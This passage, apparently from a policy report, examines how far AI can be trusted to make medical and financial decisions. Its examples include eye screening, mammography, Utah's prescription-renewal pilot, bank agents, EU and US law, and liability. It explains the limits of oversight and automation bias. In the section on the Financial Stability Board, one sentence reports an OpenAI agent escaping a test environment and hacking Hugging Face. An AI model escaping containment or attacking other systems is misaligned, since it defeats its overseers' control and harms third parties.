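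The evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the system. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% before the trial began.

The system misses one case in eight. If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it misses about 31, who make up 4% of the people it clears. Letting it act alone may still be reasonable, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative is often no test at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21, who were younger than the FDA's authorisation covers. Everyone assigned to the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination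 within six months, compared with 22% of those the clinic referred to a specialist. Of the patients the software referred, 64% then saw a specialist.

The FDA authorised the system only for use with one model of camera, in adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. It checks for one disease and does not treat patients.

### Mammograms that only one radiologist reads

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. A person still looked at every image, so the trial delegated only the decision about whether a second reader was needed.

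Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by ordinary double reading. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In January 2026, they reported in *The Lancet* 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's standard, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The apparent 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

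The trial needed so many women because only 175 of them had an interval cancer. It tested one AI system in one country. The radiologists also saw the AI's score and its marks on suspicious regions, so the results reflect the combined effect of the sorting, the score and the marks.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is the closest to the invented clinic, because Doctronic describes its software as a multi-agent system and the result is a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

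A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer dose or schedule. The patient then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

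The software can renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, and it cannot start or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances and warfarin, though it includes the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

The agreement uses staged delegation, which means removing human review in steps as evidence accumulates:

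1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fortune (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers as the agreement. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software. Its description of the phases gives no minimum score that the software must reach to move on, whereas the eye-screening trial did set minimum scores.

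Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Because this was a different task, the results provide little evidence about whether the AI would notice that a long-standing drug no longer suits a patient. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study.

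Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician agreed with the software. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

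The 97% agreement figure is generous because a second physician saw only the cases to which the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they knew what the software had recommended. The published results give percentages without the number of cases. The state has since begun an independent review. Yesil (2026) points out in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement shows that the software follows the protocol, not that patients avoid harm.

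About three months into the pilot, the state's own update reported no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, however, outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a physician authorised every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state was holding it back. The founders had told Fortune it could reach tens of thousands of patients in its first year.

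Other companies are nevertheless joining. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. According to Yesil, the new pilots include first prescriptions for acne. This is a larger step than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has yet chosen the treatment.

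### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

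*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 250 clean cases therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.2%. At that rate, 12 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a wrong renewal before any physician looked at it. It would take about 30,000 clean cases to show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is wrong. A single failure in *n* cases would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 cases.

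The rule assumes that the physicians notice every failure. If their catch rate is *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*):

| Cases with no failure found | Reviewers catch every failure | They catch 50% | They catch 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

A hospital that plans to delegate on the strength of a clean record should therefore measure its reviewers first, for example with planted errors.

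The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, so a clean record would provide almost no evidence about rivaroxaban in particular. Fortune's version of the terms would be considerably stricter, requiring 250 reviews in each of the nine drug categories, or 2,250 in total, but the bound for each category would still be 1.2%.

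The count also applies to only one version of the software. Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it overly cautious. This might well help patients, but the reviews so far would then cover an earlier version. Loosening the criteria is also the kind of change most likely to add wrong approvals.

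The acceptable bound on the error rate depends on the harm an error could cause and on the alternative to using AI. The FDA authorised a screening test that missed 13% of retinal disease because patients repeat the test every year. A 1.2% chance that a renewal causes a serious bleed would probably be too high, unless physicians' own renewals are about as risky. If physicians audit 10% of renewals, the pilot would need 300,000 renewals for them to review 30,000, so a one-year pilot of this size cannot show whether the risk of rare disasters is acceptable. The state could instead delegate renewals only for drugs where a mistake would do little harm, and leave the rest to physicians.

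### Fraud blocks, loans and outside agents

Banks can collect this much evidence far more quickly. Their software approves or declines each card payment in a fraction of a second, and a large bank handles 30,000 payments in minutes. Wrongly blocked payments and missed fraud both tend to come to light, because customers can confirm by text message that a blocked payment was genuine and can see payments they did not make. Not every customer reports a mistake, but the bank learns enough within weeks to adjust the software. Most wrong blocks are also easy to undo, though a traveller with only one card may be left unable to pay in the meantime.

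Automatic credit decisions are also common, but feedback is slower. Upstart, an American lending platform, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 went through with no human involvement. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart's own tests, in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Such comparisons depend on assumptions about people who never received a loan. An institution can also reverse a delegation, as the Chinese lender did when it brought back its loan officers after more than two years of AI decisions.

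Banks are much less willing to let other companies' agents act for their customers. Besides Citigroup and Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked such agents, according to Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026). Some customers had given an agent their login and password. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that a payment made this way does not count as unauthorised, because the customer shared the credentials. Albu reports that Citigroup still lets customers give some outside services read-only access, so an agent may be able to view an account without being able to move money out of it.

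The banks blocked agents on little published evidence of failures. News reports described agents that seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, but a source told Dunya News that Morgan Stanley had seen no such case, and the head of the broker Charles Schwab said it seldom had to block an agent. The stronger reason for blocking is that a bank cannot tell whose agent it is dealing with or what the customer allowed it to do. It therefore has no record from which to estimate how often agents fail. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online identity, told Daly that blocking is right until agents carry credentials that a bank can verify.

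Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association of auditors and security professionals, told Daly that auditors of agents must test the whole sequence of steps, including unexpected paths, as well as single steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. He wants companies to reassess their controls when they change an agent's model, tools, prompt or mandate, with more effort for riskier changes. A hospital could restart its count of clean cases after the same kinds of change.

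### Must a clinician keep the decision?

Nicholson Price's best argument for medical AI that works without constant supervision is that it can help clinics that have no specialists. If a clinic has no eye specialist and a screening tool needs one to check its answers, he told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool". The Regulatory Review reports that he wants developers to test such systems with minimal clinician oversight before they reach the market, and experts to audit random samples afterwards.

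The argument applies well to eye screening. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties also have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

The places with the fewest clinicians may also be the worst at detecting a failing system. Price cites an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's equipment and surroundings rather than of the disease. A national test might not reveal such a problem. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Better-resourced hospitals did so more often. Price's proposal therefore depends on another body, such as a regulator or a large medical centre, auditing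 systems for poorer clinics.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objects that a renewal is itself a medical decision. In April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after the launch. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the patient still needs the drug. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The objection is serious because Doctronic's agreement rate could not reveal this problem. A renewal can satisfy every guideline for a drug even if no one mentions a better treatment.

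Others supported the Board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged it to press for safeguards that preserve physicians' oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote that a renewal should remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. The group is partly concerned about accountability, since clinicians can be held responsible for their mistakes in ways that software cannot.

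The state refused to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that the system was operating safely and at the standard of care. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but this answers the Board's objection only for the first phase. The state and the Board have since formed a joint working group.

Much of this disagreement depends on how physicians handle renewals now. The Board describes a careful reassessment, while Doctronic's proposal says clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient or after a standard set of questions. If Doctronic is right, its software may ask patients more questions than a busy clinic does. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning patients to the software or to their usual clinic and comparing their health a year later. Utah has so far deferred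 most outcome measures to later phases.

Keeping the decision with a clinician does not guarantee safety either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians could ask GPT-4o for advice but made every decision themselves. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 of those. In 67 of the 115 (58%), this advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes.

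The same clinicians often ignored good advice. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 consultations, and the model's advice reduced or removed the risk in 118 (22%) of these. In 362 consultations, a clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite the model's helpful guidance.

On these figures, the clinicians acted on harmful advice more readily than on helpful advice. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because in many of the cases with major concerns the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, which would have remained even if the clinician had never read the advice. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had suffered harm as a result. Still, clinicians who were free to reject the advice stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations. The study does not show that the model would have done better alone, since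 it worked from notes that the clinicians had written and nobody tested it without them.

### What patients want

In a November 2026 Gallup poll, over half of US adults said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients were more open to this than healthcare providers assumed.

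Both sides can find support in that result. A clinician on the loop, who can override decisions but doesn't approve each one, might satisfy many of these patients. But they presumably expect that clinician to notice mistakes. A hospital that reassures them with a reviewer who catches 16% of errors is overstating how well they are protected.

Other surveys suggest more caution. An Ohio State University poll of 1,007 adults found that openness to AI in one's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*. Yet 51% had used AI to help with important health decisions without consulting a professional. People may object less to AI advice than to someone else deciding to use AI in their care. A majority in Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) wanted more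 say over whether their providers use AI, which fits this reading.

### Oversight after the launch

Price's audits and Utah's third phase both rely on people continuing to check a system once it is in use, but published studies rarely describe how anyone does this. In a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after deployment (Yesil, 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*).

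That headline overstates the evidence, because twelve studies are a small sample and a hospital may monitor a system without describing it in a paper. But a larger review found a similar pattern. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI medical devices and found that only 9% mentioned a prospective study to monitor the device after it went on sale.

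A hospital that wants to delegate eye screening can look up how often IDx-DR missed disease in its 2018 trial. It would have a harder time finding out how other clinics check that the software still performs as well, or who has the authority to switch it off.

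## What law and regulators require, and who is liable

The law largely determines whether a hospital must keep checking a system after launch and who is liable when the checks fail. Most of the rules require that a person be able to step in, but few require evidence that this person catches mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and Article 14 sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems need. The Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own loan system on a general-purpose language model would probably be both.

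The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover most of what makes a reviewer effective, but not the reviewer's motives. For example, neither article forbids a bank from paying a loan officer a bonus for every letter she clears.

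Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that named any cognitive bias. The final text gives little explanation, but they found a fuller one in an opinion of the European Parliament. Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, so that a system meant to support them ends up deciding. It wanted safe design and training to overcome the bias, whereas Article 14 requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is weak protection, since flawed advice in the trial in Pakistan still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training.

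Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias also depends on motivation and on how the workplace is organised, which the deployer controls. For example, a vendor could put a clear warning in the manual, but physicians might still over-rely on the system if the hospital gives them only 15 seconds per order.

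A court could easily check whether the stop button works, whether the manual describes known weaknesses, and whether the reviewer had the training and authority to override. It would struggle to establish that automation bias caused a particular decision because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the right answer is often unknown. When a bank refuses an applicant, for example, no one can observe whether that person would have repaid. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could also require tests of how often reviewers catch planted errors, which would give a court definite evidence to examine.

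The Act covers some uses in medicine and finance and omits others:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosis software that an outside body must certify as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
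| Detecting financial fraud | No | – |
| Handling private health insurance claims | Not listed | – |
| Trading shares | Not listed | – |

Amendments made in 2026 set these dates. The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the first three uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. No hospital or bank has to comply with Article 14 yet.

A chain of agents makes the boundary harder to draw. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, and a vendor might argue that its document agent is one of them. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. A regulator could also treat all the bank's agents as one credit-scoring system, which would be the better reading because the electrician's refusal began with the document agent's mistake.

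### When a score counts as the decision

Older EU law already limits decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

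The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

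The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because a lender usually cannot explain another company's score, and the agency would not have to explain it if the score were not a decision.

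The judgment sets no rate of agreement above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. The rate is poor evidence by itself, since even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with a very accurate model. It is more informative to look at what the officer could see and how she used it. European data protection authorities take a similar approach in their guidance on Article 22. They say the review should be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

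The loan officer in the invented bank would fail this test. She can stop the letter, but she sees only the letter, so she has no data to consider. If the bank were in the EU, its refusal would probably count as an automated decision even though she approved it.

With that classification, the electrician could demand that someone look at his case properly. In a second judgment, in February 2025, the Court added that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how a system actually used their data. That case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. Such an explanation could have shown the electrician that the bank had counted only one of his accounts.

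Because the invented bank lends in pounds, British law would apply instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with rules that allow most automated decisions, as long as the firm informs people and lets them contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the quality of the review is part of the legal test, although the courts have not yet settled how much involvement is enough.

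### American rules for clinicians, insurers and banks

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14, so the rules vary by regulator and by state.

Some software that advises clinicians does not need the FDA's authorisation, because a 2016 law excludes it from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise a health professional, not a patient, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

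In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exclusion narrowly. It generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer or supported urgent decisions, partly because it expected more automation bias in those situations. In January 2026 it said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A diagnosis agent that proposes nitrofurantoin and shows its reasons might therefore reach American clinics without FDA review. An ordering agent that sends the prescription itself should not qualify, since it does more than recommend.

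The exclusion depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation, but they may not do so, or may find wrong reasons convincing. The FDA could ask developers to run a test that gives clinicians some wrong recommendations and the usual amount of time to check them.

Several states regulate who may refuse to pay for care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only physicians and other qualified health professionals, not AI tools, to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

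Arizona's version requires individual review, which makes it the most useful against bulk denials like those ProPublica reported at Cigna. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, so a rule that only required a doctor's decision might not have changed much. Requiring individual review gives a regulator grounds to ask how long each case took and whether the doctor opened the file. These laws mostly protect patients from incorrect denials. An AI system that approves a claim without a doctor usually does the patient no harm, so a state can reasonably leave approvals to software.

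The most detailed American document for banks is a framework for examiners that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published in November 2026. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent presidential order that covers everything previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. Guidance on other models is in a separate document that the OCC (2026) and two other regulators updated in April.

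The OCC's framework bases risk on the possible consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people supervise the system, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop needs "practical ability to intervene" as well as authority. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, not just average performance. This would be useful for a system whose overall accuracy looks reassuring.

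The framework creates no enforceable requirements and consistently describes what banks "may" do. But Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks follow such guidance closely in practice. The OCC used AI to prepare the document and states that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

### More approvals or clearer accountability

Officials disagree about whether people should approve more of what AI agents do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, moved towards more human approval during 2026.

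In June the FSB published draft guidance that listed several forms of oversight. It said that having a person approve every decision might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it described a "human in command", who decides how much autonomy the system has and sets its limits. It recommended human approval for high-risk actions and large payments, but accepted that some monitoring may have to be continuous or carried out by other AI systems. Even then, the institution and the individuals responsible would remain accountable.

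In its final guidance, published in October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB had received comments on its draft, and financial institutions had become more interested in agents. Policymakers had also become worried about incidents elsewhere, such as one in July when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

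The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now asks firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because a manager who judged an agent as she would a new employee might see it handle difficult files and wrongly assume that it could be trusted with simple ones.

Doubts about having people approve every decision are much older than LLM agents. The Parliament opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote warned that keeping a human in the loop to correct a system would not always be feasible. The OCC's framework also lets banks consider the number of operations when deciding how closely people should be involved.

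A simple calculation supports these doubts. Suppose the invented bank's agents take five actions on each of 1,000 applications a day, and an officer needs two minutes to judge each action. Reviewing all 5,000 actions would take about 167 hours a day. The bank's officers have only 35 hours, which allows about 25 seconds per action.

Stressing overall accountability has a different weakness. Naming an executive who must answer for the loan system reduces wrong refusals only if the executive then improves the agents, the limits on them or the review. Risk-based triggers are a reasonable compromise because they reserve reviewers' time for the cases with the most at stake. Whether they work still depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, and neither position offers much guidance on how high that share should be.

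The June draft came closest to addressing this. The FSB wanted firms to assess whether their overseers are effective and to reward them for the quality of their decisions. It also suggested investigating reviewers who approve everything or override the agents very often, although a high approval rate is weak evidence without a test of which errors the reviewers catch.

All of this guidance leaves the details to firms, and the financial industry wants to keep it that way. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and investment firms, asked the FSB during its consultation not to let its recommendations become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Firms differ enough to justify some flexibility, but a regulator could let each bank choose its method of review and still require it to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

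### What mock jurors decided

In a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the physician gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused harm. American courts have decided few cases about how AI advice affects that standard, so researchers have turned to simulated trials.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on one such study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist that the scan was clear or had flagged the abnormality.

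When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer sided with the patient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, or when they learned the AI's error rate.

Comparing versions of the same case suggests that a radiologist who misses something is less likely to be found liable if the AI missed it too. This comparison is more useful than the percentages themselves, which don't predict real verdicts because real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

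This gives a reviewer an incentive to accept false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrides every flag, she misses five patients with a brain bleed. If all five sued and real juries behaved like the mock jurors, she would lose three or four of the cases. If she accepts every flag, 95 people have an unnecessary follow-up scan, but they are unlikely to sue her for it. Accepting every flag is therefore the legally safe choice, even though it means she no longer catches any false alarms.

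Accepting all the flags may also be right for patients. It does more good than harm if a missed bleed is more than 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan (95 divided by 5), which is plausible. But fear of a lawsuit would also lead her to accept them if the follow-up were a risky biopsy and the suspected disease were mild. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

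Telling jurors the AI's error rate helps a physician who overrode it, because the decision looks less reckless. If only 5% of the disputed flags are right, a careful radiologist will reject many of them. A hospital that measures how often its AI is wrong therefore protects its physicians as well as its patients. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a physician's legal risk, which encourages a practice hospitals want, provided physicians have time for it.

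### Blaming the person with least control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame and so shields the company behind a system. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argued that years of automated flying had given pilots little practice at handling such a situation.

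People seem to assign blame the same way in medicine. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that responsibility shifts unduly to physicians because others see them as controlling the technology. Bettelheim reports that physicians consistently appeared more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that bought it or the regulator.

In the invented clinic, the physician who signs the order for nitrofurantoin could be a moral crumple zone. The history agent left a poor kidney result out of its summary, and nothing on her screen suggests that a result is missing. She didn't choose the agents, design the screen or decide how many orders she must sign in a day. A court might still ask why she didn't open the record. The question would be fair if she had ten minutes for each patient, but much less fair if the hospital had planned her day assuming she would rely on the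 summary.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing this liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide which party covers the other's legal losses. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

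The AMA represents the physicians it wants to protect, and a complete shield from liability would give them one less reason to check an AI's advice before accepting it. It would be better to protect physicians who checked what they reasonably could, and to hold the hospital or the vendor liable for what the screen did not show them. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong does not have this drawback, and it made them more lenient.

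A more radical proposal would make the AI company the responsible provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group. Under the bill, a state would license companies to treat patients with AI, sometimes without a person supervising each case. A company would have a provider-patient relationship with the people who rely on its service, so it could not shift blame to a reviewing physician when no physician had reviewed the case.

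The weak point is the licence. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Full licensing would require the AI to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year, but neither state passed one. The AMA holds that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

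The EU is making AI developers easier to sue, without licensing their products as physicians. From 9 December 2026, its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. This matters in multi-agent systems, where each vendor could otherwise blame another. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it could help the woman in the clinic but not the electrician.

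### Senior managers and the staff below them

British banking law places personal responsibility on people much higher in the organisation. Under the Senior Managers Regime, introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis, every senior manager at a bank has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

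A regulator has already used the regime against an executive who relied on a supplier's technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. A manager whose bank buys its loan agents from a vendor could face similar questions about how the bank tested them.

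An executive usually has far more control over a system than the person who signs its outputs. A chief information officer can delay a launch, hire more reviewers or have the screens redesigned, but a patient may sue a physician who can do none of these things over a single order. The British regime therefore avoids much of Elish's objection, although it does not compensate customers, who must claim from the bank. Fines under it are rare, so the threat may feel remote.

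How a manager responds depends on what regulators accept as reasonable steps. If a signature on every letter is enough, the easiest defence is to add more signatures, which leaves loan officers less time for each letter. If regulators ask what share of planted errors the officers catch, the manager has a reason to give them fewer letters and better information.

A radiologist may accept too many of an AI's flags because a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit. The loan officer faces little risk of being sued in this way. The regulators' conduct rules require her to act with due skill, care and diligence, but her daily incentives come mostly from the bank's targets. She may approve too many of the AI's refusals because reopening a file takes forty minutes and nobody asks her about the refusals she let through.
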